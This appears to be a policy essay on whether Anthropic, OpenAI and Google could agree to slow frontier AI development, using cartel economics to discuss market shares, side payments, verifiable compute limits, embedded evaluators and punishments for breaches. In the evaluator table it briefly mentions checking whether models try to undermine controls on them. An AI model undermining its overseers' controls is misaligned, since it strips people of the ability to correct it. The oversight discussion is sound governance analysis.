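Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into the Intelligence Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62, five points more than the previous Astra, and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 60. Google's best model therefore trailed Anthropic's by about as much as OpenAI had gained between two versions of Astra.

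Even these small gaps depend partly on how much computing a model uses for each answer. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, reports that the leaders tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs below its maximum effort setting.

A separate measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. On 26 November, Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, put both companies' best public models at about 174 on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, confirms that these two models top the index.

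An earlier comparison by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. The rise to 174 may partly reflect a change in how Epoch calculates the scores, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

Anthropic and OpenAI stand out for their revenue among companies that mainly sell AI models. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion over nine months, according to the amended prospectus for its share sale, cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI publishes no accounts, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter and about $22.4 billion over nine months.

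Counting developers by computing power gives the highest total, seven. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* argues that power increasingly lies with Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, which run the data centres. Meta and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) train their own models and are also spending heavily. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion in equity and that SpaceX has a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. The other two developers are Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent most of their computing.

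| Definition | Developers that meet it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, late November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Best model within five points of the top of the Intelligence Index, mid-November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| About $10 billion or more in quarterly revenue, mainly from AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Very large computing resources and its own frontier-scale models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | 5 |
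| Very large computing resources, whoever's models it uses | The same five, Amazon, Microsoft | 7 |

The last two rows are rough counts rather than a ranking of chips owned. Pejic (2026) notes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that Amazon and Microsoft rely heavily on other companies' models, so it is debatable whether they are frontier developers.

The capability count is the most useful for a limit that starts immediately, because only companies near the frontier could make it pointless right away. A limit meant to last several years would also have to account for companies with the computing power to catch up. By Selten's standard, three developers are few and seven are many. The table covers only American companies, so it leaves out Chinese developers, and it also omits developers that publish their models for anyone to run.

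### How the three leaders differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar ability, but the companies behind them are much less alike.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, November 2026 | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| Third-quarter AI revenue | $16.96 billion (prospectus) | About $10 billion (press reports) | Partly bundled with other products |
| Computing | Mostly rented, with about $895 billion of purchases and leases ahead | About $750 billion of commitments | Designs its own chips and owns its cloud |
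| Other income | Very little | Very little | Search, advertising and cloud services |
| Chief executive's or AI chief's position on pacing | Proposed it | Supports it | Supports it |

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably smaller than it seems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* explains that Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI leaves out the share those companies keep. But Anthropic was very likely still ahead in the third quarter, because the cloud companies would have to keep 41% of everything it sold to bring its revenue down to OpenAI's level.

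OpenAI may be catching up with Anthropic, whose current annualised revenue Parekh puts at $81 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* repeats a Reuters report, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

These two companies can't easily wait for profits. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It also depends on a few customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue over nine months. However, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107 billion in November from its share sale and a private placement, so it could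 afford a slowdown for some time.

OpenAI is under more pressure than Anthropic. According to Pejic, its operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's $567 million, which would be about $13.6 billion, though Pejic warns that the two companies' accounts differ. Unlike the financially weak cartel members in Levenstein and Suslow's sample, OpenAI has investors who finance its losses, but it has to keep persuading them that it can grow. A pause that saved money on training might help it persuade them, or it might make them think OpenAI had lost the race.

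Google can pay for AI out of other income, so it could wait longer under an agreement and survive a longer race if the agreement failed. As in the capacity example, the firm best able to keep an agreement may also be the hardest to punish.

The companies also depend on one another more than rivals usually do. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* also lists SpaceXAI as an Anthropic supplier.

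Google and Amazon each own Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price of $83. This gives Google only a weak reason not to harm Anthropic, because a stake of that size is about 7% of the company. If Google raced in the earlier one-round example and reduced Anthropic's profit by 8, Google would lose about 0.5 through its shares.

AI firms that make similar public statements about danger may have different intentions. Anthropic's prospectus, as thezvi reads it, claims that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that using AI to speed up research could make models advance faster than safety work.

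If thezvi's reading is right, even the developer that proposed pacing has told investors in its prospectus that its business depends on the activity it wants to limit. The wording is weak evidence of what executives believe, though, because lawyers write a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic form a duopoly

An agreement between two companies would be much simpler, and several commentators think AI already has only two serious competitors, though they disagree about which two. In September, the blogger Alberto wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Parekh called the same pair a "two-horse race" in November. Eight days later, Pejic used the phrase for Anthropic and Google, arguing that OpenAI's losses would leave it short of capital.

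The case for OpenAI and Anthropic is strongest on revenue and the Epoch index. It is weaker on the Intelligence Index, which a Google model led until Fable 5.2 overtook it. Google's AI sales are also easy to underestimate, because customers buy much of its AI as part of Google Workspace and Google Cloud. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and Google didn't, Google could soon take the lead.

Even on revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI don't much resemble the pairs that worried the European Commission. Pejic cites research by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that puts Anthropic's share of business spending on API access to language models at 55%, nearly double OpenAI's. In the pattern Davies and Olczak found, a leader with 55% and a runner-up below 37% counted as a single dominant firm rather than a pair likely to collude. The comparison is only suggestive, because this spending is just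 part of the market and OpenAI is stronger among consumers.

Experiments on pairs may also overstate how easily OpenAI and Anthropic would agree. Davies and Olczak point out that real firms, unlike students in a laboratory, can build trust over many years. But former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames a deep schism between the companies for much of the race. OpenAI has also been cutting prices to take business customers from Anthropic. Two firms with that history might find it harder to agree than three firms with less resentment between them.

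Any workable agreement would therefore need at least Google as a third member. That raises the patience threshold in the price-setting model from 0.5 to 0.67, which is probably manageable for companies that can meet, talk and admit evaluators. Deciding how much each of the three should slow down is a harder problem.

### Who should slow down, and by how much

Asking every developer to cut its pace by the same percentage can favour whoever is ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has 100 points of capability and gains 20 a year. A follower has 90 points and gains 25 a year, partly by learning from the leader. The follower catches up after two years, and from then on they advance together. If both halve their pace, the follower needs four years to catch up.

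Suppose also that the leading developer earns 14 a year and the other earns 6, while two level developers earn 10 each. The danger from racing causes each developer an expected loss of 1 a year, which an agreement removes. The next table shows totals over four years, ignoring interest.

| Arrangement | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 44 | 28 | 72 |
| Both halve their pace | 56 | 24 | 80 |
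| Both halve their pace, and the leader pays the follower 2 a year | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| The leader slows by 50% and the follower by 40% | 48 | 32 | 80 |

The equal cut makes the two developers better off in total, but only the leader gains. It earns 12 more than it would by racing, while the follower earns 4 less. The follower would refuse unless it put its loss from the dangers of racing at 2 or more a year, twice the assumed amount.

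A side payment solves this problem. Any total between 4 and 12 over the four years leaves both developers at least as well off as racing, and a payment of 8 splits the gain equally. The leader could pay in cash, supply computing power or license its technology.

An unequal limit gives the same result without a payment. If the follower slows by only 40%, it gains 15 points a year while the leader gains 10, and it catches up after two years, just as it would have by racing. This would suit developers that want to avoid paying a rival, but the leader has to trust the follower more. The leader can stop a yearly payment as soon as the follower breaks the agreement, but it can't recover two years of lost advantage.

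Real developers would first have to agree on who was leading. The two indexes rank Anthropic and OpenAI in different orders, and both cover only public models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published an internal measure of how well the company's models predict text. Parekh reads the chart as showing that an unreleased OpenAI model already does better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Each company calculates this measure on its own data, so rivals can't use it to compare their models.

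They would also have to agree on the baseline speed for the cut. On the same measure, OpenAI's models improved about 15 times as fast in 2026 as in the previous three years. If OpenAI halved its 2026 pace, its models would still be improving more than seven times as fast as before. A developer whose progress had been steadier would gain much less from using 2026 as the baseline.

The companies could find it easier to reach an agreement early, while they are uncertain who will be ahead. OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's was about 1.7 times OpenAI's. Suppose each developer in the example expects an even chance of being the leader when an equal cut takes effect. Each then expects 40 from the agreement and 36 from racing, so both would sign without any side payment. Once the positions are clear, the follower again expects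 24 from the agreement and 28 from racing, and would want either compensation or a way out.

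## Choosing a limit that rivals can check

Before developers can divide a slowdown among themselves, they have to decide what to limit. Under Amodei's September plan, as Holland & Knight read it, developers could limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. They could also set checkpoints, requiring a model with a certain dangerous ability to pass safety tests before its developer took it further. Other candidates are release dates, the time between model generations, and the share of computing power each company devotes to safety.

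A useful limit is one that rivals can check and that slows a developer down. Few candidates do well on both.

### Competing on whatever the agreement leaves out

Economists call it semicollusion when firms collude on one thing and compete on another. *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market* (Steen and Sørgard, 1999) describes a well-known case. Norway's three cement producers sold through a common sales office, which divided domestic sales according to each firm's production capacity. Each firm therefore had a reason to build more capacity than it needed, and the industry exported the surplus at lower prices.

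Suppose three firms share a domestic market of 240 units in proportion to their capacity. Each can produce 100, so each sells 80. If one firm expands its capacity to 140, its quota rises to about 99. The other two then expand to 140, and all three are back to selling 80, each with 60 units of spare capacity instead of 20.

*Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (Fershtman and Gandal, 1994) shows in a model that semicollusion can leave firms worse off than open competition, because they spend so much competing on what the agreement doesn't cover. If a limit pushed AI developers from large, visible training runs into secretive research, they might also end up in the same race with less warning of where it was going.

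### Six possible limits

| Limit | What outsiders can see | What a developer can hide | How it could comply and still compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Data centres, power supply, chip purchases | Which chips are training models | Improve algorithms and data |
| Share of research done by AI | Very little | Almost all of it | Have staff sign off on work that AI did |
| Time between generations | Launch dates and version names | Unreleased models | Call a new model an update |
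| Capability thresholds | Scores of released models | Scores of internal models | Improve abilities that the tests leave out |
| Release dates | The date itself | Training and internal use | Keep training and release later |
| Share of compute spent on safety | Whatever the company publishes | How it really uses its chips | Count product work as safety work |

Training compute leaves the most physical evidence. Satellite images and power contracts give outsiders a fair idea of how many chips a company has, but the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next. Some companies can also see more of their rivals' computing than others. Google rents computing to Anthropic and can probably tell roughly how much Anthropic uses, but Anthropic can't see how much Google uses in its own data centres.

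The larger problem is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer that froze its training compute for two years could end up with a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start of the freeze.

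METR's recent study of Anthropic gives a more direct reason to doubt compute limits. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR as confident that Anthropic's acceleration "was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". A rule that only kept compute from growing faster than before would not have prevented that acceleration. A hard cap might still have slowed Anthropic, because experiments also need chips.

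A limit on AI's share of research would address the cause more directly, since METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic is delegating a growing share of development to AI systems, but that share is very hard to measure. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, while METR estimated an overall speed-up of about two times. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

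The definition of AI's share also matters. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with little fully autonomous work so far, so a ban on autonomous research would leave most of the current speed-up in place.

A minimum time between generations, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, would not slow a developer that would have spent that time on testing anyway. The wait would also apply only to a "significantly" more capable model, so somebody would have to define "significantly". Under a rule for gains of more than five points on the Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been exempt because it gained exactly five. Rivals also can't tell from launch dates when a model was ready. For example, METR's report covers three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October.

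Capability thresholds are also hard for rivals to check when models are unreleased. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

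Even people with access to a company's private information can disagree with it about whether a model has crossed a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report. Rivals with less information and more suspicion would probably find such a dispute much harder to settle.

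A limit on release dates is the easiest to check but may protect the least. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A limit on releases would not have prevented it either. Under such a limit, developers could also keep training better models and using them internally, then release several at once when the agreement ended.

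A promise to spend a share of compute on safety has a discouraging precedent. In 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported the following year, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that amount. The pledge was also weaker than it sounded because it didn't grow with the company's compute. If a company's total compute triples, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the new total. Safety work is also hard to separate from product work, since training a model to follow instructions reliably serves both.

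Written risk reports would be no harder to game. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept a separate policy of its own.

The most promising combination is probably a cap on training compute plus a waiting period before companies use new models internally. Rivals can see evidence of whether a company is keeping to the cap, and the waiting period covers some of the AI-driven research that the cap would miss. Rivals would still need someone inside each company to check that it observes the waiting period.

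### Frequent releases and rare training runs

Frequent interaction helps a cartel, and AI developers interact frequently, judging by their releases. Epoch AI found that the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. If developers had agreed on release dates, rivals would know of a breach the same day and could often respond with their own models within weeks.

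Large training runs are much rarer. Rivals may not see the results of one until long after its developer has started using the model internally, so the detection delay in the earlier formula could be long.

The earlier example with a decisive lead shows roughly how much the choice of limit matters. In that example, keeping the agreement was worth 100, and defecting was worth 70 plus 4.46 for each percentage point of probability of winning a decisive lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each month of undetected racing adds one percentage point to that probability.

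| What rivals watch | When they notice | Value of defection | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual use of chips and power | After 1 month | 74 | Keep the agreement |
| Training records, through an evaluator | After 2 months | 79 | Keep the agreement |
| Internal use of the finished model | After 5 months | 92 | Keep the agreement |
| The public release | After 8 months | 106 | Defect |

The agreement fails once detection takes about seven months. This calculation overstates the agreement's stability because it assumes that the danger from a secret training run ends when rivals notice it. Rivals would still need time to train a competing model, and the defector could keep improving its own.

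Detection may be slow even with good access. METR needed about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator who continuously monitored one agreed quantity should be faster than METR, which was measuring acceleration for the first time.

### How AC-Treuhand checked a cartel's figures

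Cartels often had an outsider do the checking. Fides, the Swiss company that handled the cartonboard producers' figures, also served the European makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics and rubber. AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, took over that work in 1993.

The peroxide producers had agreed on market shares in 1971. According to the European Commission, the consultants collected each producer's sales figures, calculated how far it had strayed from its agreed share and passed on the results. They also organised meetings and kept the original agreement in a safe. They printed the agreed shares on pink and red paper so that nobody would carry a sheet out of the building by mistake, and reimbursed travel costs so that the trips would not appear in the producers' accounts.

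The cartel lasted until the end of 1999, although its members had fallen out badly around 1992. AC-Treuhand could identify members who were selling too much, but it couldn't make them agree on what each member's share should be. The Commission fined it a symbolic €1,000 in 2003, then €348,000 in 2009 for similar work for producers of heat stabilisers, another group of plastics additives. The EU's highest court upheld the second decision in 2015, although AC-Treuhand had never sold any of the products.

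AC-Treuhand worked for all the members at once, so none had to trust an inspector that a rival had picked. It also reduced confidential figures to each firm's deviation from its quota, a simple measure the others could act on. AI developers would want both features, but they would need more checking than AC-Treuhand could offer, because a cartel's customers also know what they bought, while a training run may have no customers.

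### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for "verifiability" and compares them with the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Banks don't choose these supervisors, who answer to the state, whereas NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators.

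Anthropic began in September with the consulting company Accenture and gave METR employee-like access in October. OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November. By December, the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
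| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrower access; needs approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls on them | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
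| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators look for dangerous models and careless practices. This work matters for safety, but it doesn't include comparing a company's speed with an agreed limit, so a rival couldn't use the findings to decide whether to slow down. A restraint agreement would need to add that comparison to the evaluators' work, and it would need evaluators at Google too.

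#### What they can see

At Anthropic, METR's team has company computers, an office and roughly the same access as the internal staff who assess risk. The team does not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

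OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the scope is very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

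This would be a serious weakness in a restraint agreement, because someone who knew about a secret training run would be unlikely to report it through the company running it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's September promise of employee-like access.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The pilots are short enough that a developer wanting to cheat could wait for the evaluators to leave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise.

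#### What they can report

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

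Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which would be a useful warning to rivals even without the details.

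The announced terms cover reports to the company and to the public. Rivals get no separate report, so they learn only what the public learns.

METR's separate study of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a test of whether an evaluator can measure pace. The study began before the embedded programme, drew on internal benchmark scores, compute figures and about 15 interviews, and produced a report of around 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

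The study still gave the public new information. METR concluded that Anthropic's own public risk report had understated the acceleration, which is a good argument against relying on what companies report about themselves. But the estimate of a doubled pace was imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. If developers had agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times the old rate, METR could have said only that Anthropic was probably over the limit. Anthropic's rivals would then have faced the same kind of ambiguous signal that Green and Porter's firms face. It would be easier to judge whether a developer had exceeded a cap on chip-hours than a cap on "progress".

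#### Who pays them

The members of the peroxide cartel paid AC-Treuhand and had good reason to want honest figures about each other, whereas a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has reason to want a lenient one.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. By contrast, Accenture and Anthropic will each invest at least $1 billion in their joint effort over five years, according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Accenture will also work with other AI companies. A firm with that much invested in a partnership might hesitate to accuse its partner of cheating.

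Donations don't remove the problem entirely. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1, a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. He objects that the rules can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access if it publishes something unwelcome. The rules require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but don't expressly forbid control by one. Under a restraint agreement, a rival that controlled an evaluator could learn secrets or make false accusations.

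Sharing one evaluator, as the peroxide producers did, would reduce some of these problems. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work, so the company's secrets should be fairly safe. If all the developers jointly chose METR and funded it through a common pool, no single company could threaten METR's future by shutting it out, and any company that shut it out would be openly breaking the agreement.

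### Checking what the chips are doing

An evaluator can check a compute limit partly by comparing the chip-hours a developer has available with the chip-hours it has recorded. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which makes 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 65 million, the missing 7 million could run almost 10,000 chips all month. The gap may be innocent, since chips break down or sit idle, but the evaluator can ask the developer to explain it. METR has already seen figures for training compute at Anthropic.

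Records can be false, however, so researchers have looked for ways to check them against the hardware. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system for large training runs in which each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and an inspector would repeat parts of the run to check whether the recorded training produced the snapshot. Inspectors would also track chip sales to prevent anyone from building up a secret stock.

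The inspector wouldn't have to check many chips. If a secret run used 10% of them, a random check of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. For a run on 1% of the chips, the inspector would have to check about 460 for the same chance. This works only if developers can't tamper with the snapshots.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six approaches that could back one another up. One uses security features built into chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warn that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheats. They consider agreements between states, which have more means of deception than a company that lets evaluators into its offices. American developers could therefore start with audited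 records and add hardware checks later.

Amodei also supports a Chip Security bill in Congress, one of three measures aimed at slowing China's progress. The bill is mainly meant to verify where exported chips are. That would help inspectors find a hidden stock, but they couldn't tell from a chip's location whether it was being used to train a model or serve customers.

Compute checks are also weakest against the kind of cheating that METR's findings suggest. An inspector who accounts for every chip-hour may still not know whether the developer used those hours to have an AI design its successor. Someone would have to read the research to find out, and the research is what developers most want to keep from rivals.

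### When rivals know too much

Transparency usually helps collusion, but some cartels deliberately limited what members learned about each other. In the isostatic graphite cartel, members passed a calculator around the table and each secretly added its own sales. Each member could then use the total to work out its own share without seeing anyone else's.

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) argues that information about rivals makes cheating easier to catch but also helps a firm choose the best moment to cheat. A firm that can't identify that moment must weigh the average gain from cheating against the later punishment, and that gain may be too small to make cheating worthwhile.

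The earlier test illustrates this. A developer earns 10 by keeping the agreement and 6 when everyone races. Suppose a lone defector earns 20 when its rivals are in trouble and 12 when they aren't, and each is equally likely. A developer that can't tell which is the case expects to earn 16 by defecting, so its patience threshold is 0.6. If it can tell, the agreement must also hold when rivals are in trouble, and the threshold rises to (20 − 10) / (20 − 6), or 0.71. A developer could tell, for example, from news that a rival's training run had failed.

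Sugaya and Wolitzky's result applies to cartels whose members each stay in their own home market, and they accept that transparency may work better elsewhere. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI developers, who mostly compete for the same customers. Secret training runs are also much harder to detect than sales in a rival's home market. The gain from better detection therefore probably outweighs the extra temptation to cheat, if the information shared is about compliance.

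Information about who is ahead is more dangerous, as it was in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model competitors that can trade safety for speed when a disaster would hurt all of them. Learning that one is far ahead leaves them little reason to take risks, but learning that they are level gives them more reason to cut corners. Which effect matters more depends on the race, including how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close to level, so a full exchange of internal results might well show them this and encourage them to cut corners.

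Publishing technical detail carries a different risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The argument is convenient for a company with secrets to protect, but it is reasonable. Rivals don't need to know how Anthropic trains its models to tell whether it has exceeded an agreed number of chip-hours.

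Developers could therefore have a common evaluator tell them only whether each company was within the limit. This would also reduce the legal risk of exchanging sensitive information directly. But rivals can't check a yes or no answer, so they would have to trust the evaluator a great deal. McCandlish admits that the redactions had already made METR's work harder for others to verify. A second evaluator with the same access could review disputed cases. A developer that wanted to clear its name would then have to open its records to one more outsider, but not to its rivals.

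## Making it costly to break the agreement

Even reliable detection won't deter developers from exceeding their limits unless punishment follows. The threat of punishment must also be credible, meaning that the firms expected to carry it out would still prefer to do so after a breach. Economists call a plan subgame perfect if it passes this test at every point in the game, including points the firms never expect to reach.

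### Why rivals might forgive a breach

Suppose two developers each earn 10 per period under the agreement and 6 if both race, with a discount factor of 0.9. After one of them breaks the agreement, the injured developer can expect a discounted total of 60 if both race for good or 100 if both return to the agreement. Carrying out a threat to race for good would therefore leave it 40 worse off, not counting the danger from renewed racing. The defector could propose restarting the agreement the next day, and both would gain by accepting. A developer that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat, a problem economists call renegotiation.

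Racing can still be a credible punishment if the breach has destroyed trust. An injured developer that expects its rival to keep racing gets 6 by racing too and only 2 by holding back, so punishing the rival is in its own interest. Anthropic might return to racing this way. Its October prospectus, as thezvi reads it, commits the company to embedded evaluators but makes any other pacing conditional on the whole industry joining in. Anthropic has since delayed a model unilaterally, but only by weeks.

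In *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?* (1997), Barbara McCutcheon argues that laws against cartel meetings may help cartels, because firms that can't easily meet can't easily forgive each other for cheating. Developers that negotiated openly could easily meet and forgive a violation. But Cooper and Kühn, in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014), found in an experiment that the chance to renegotiate made collusion easier. Real people may be slower to forgive than the theory assumes, or an angry message may be enough punishment to deter cheating.

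### Short and proportionate punishments

*Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) examines the most effective punishments in Green and Porter's industry, where firms see the market price but not one another's output. It found that the firms need only two levels of output, a low one for normal times and a high one for punishment. One set of prices starts a punishment and another ends it. The punishment can be harsher than ordinary competition, and the firms can return to the agreement once the price suggests that they have carried out the punishment.

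A simpler version, in which everyone sees a breach, shows why developers would take part in the punishment. Suppose that after a breach both developers earn only 3 for one period and then return to the agreement. Defection is worth 16 + 0.9 × (3 + 90), or 99.7, slightly less than the 100 from keeping the agreement. If either developer refuses to take part in the punishment, it starts again the next period. Taking part is worth 93, while refusing is worth 83.7 plus the developer's earnings in that period, so each developer takes part unless refusing would earn it more than 9.3 in that period.

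One period of racing would not be a harsh enough punishment, since its payoff is 6. The developers could instead cut prices on their existing models, which would hurt them both without making any model more capable.

The injured firm still loses 7 by punishing, so it would still prefer to forgive. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) studies punishments that the firms would not all want to call off. In one such punishment, the defector holds back for a period while the injured firm races, so the defector earns 2 and the injured firm earns 16. The injured firm can then expect 106 in total, more than the 100 from forgiving. The defector can expect 92 if it accepts the punishment and 88.8 if it races again and faces the same punishment later, so it accepts. Defecting is therefore worth 98.8 in total, less than the 100 from keeping the agreement.

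Developers could use this idea without anyone racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, six months of undetected racing gave a developer a three-month lead. If that developer then stopped for six months while its rival continued at half speed, the two would be level again. An evaluator would have to confirm that the defector had stopped. A developer whose lead was already decisive would probably refuse to stop.

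Short punishments also do less harm when the evidence is wrong. An evaluator whose estimate is as imprecise as METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace might hesitate to report a breach if the report would end the agreement, but might be willing to report it if the result would be a one-month stop.

### Penalties other than racing

Several other penalties would fall mainly on the defector.

| Penalty | Who would impose it | How soon | Main weakness |
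|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeited bond | A bank holding the money, after an evaluator's finding | Days | The sum may have to be enormous |
| Contract penalty | A court or arbitrator | Months or years | The defector can dispute the breach and the contract |
| Published findings | The evaluator | Days or weeks | Customers may prefer the more capable model anyway |
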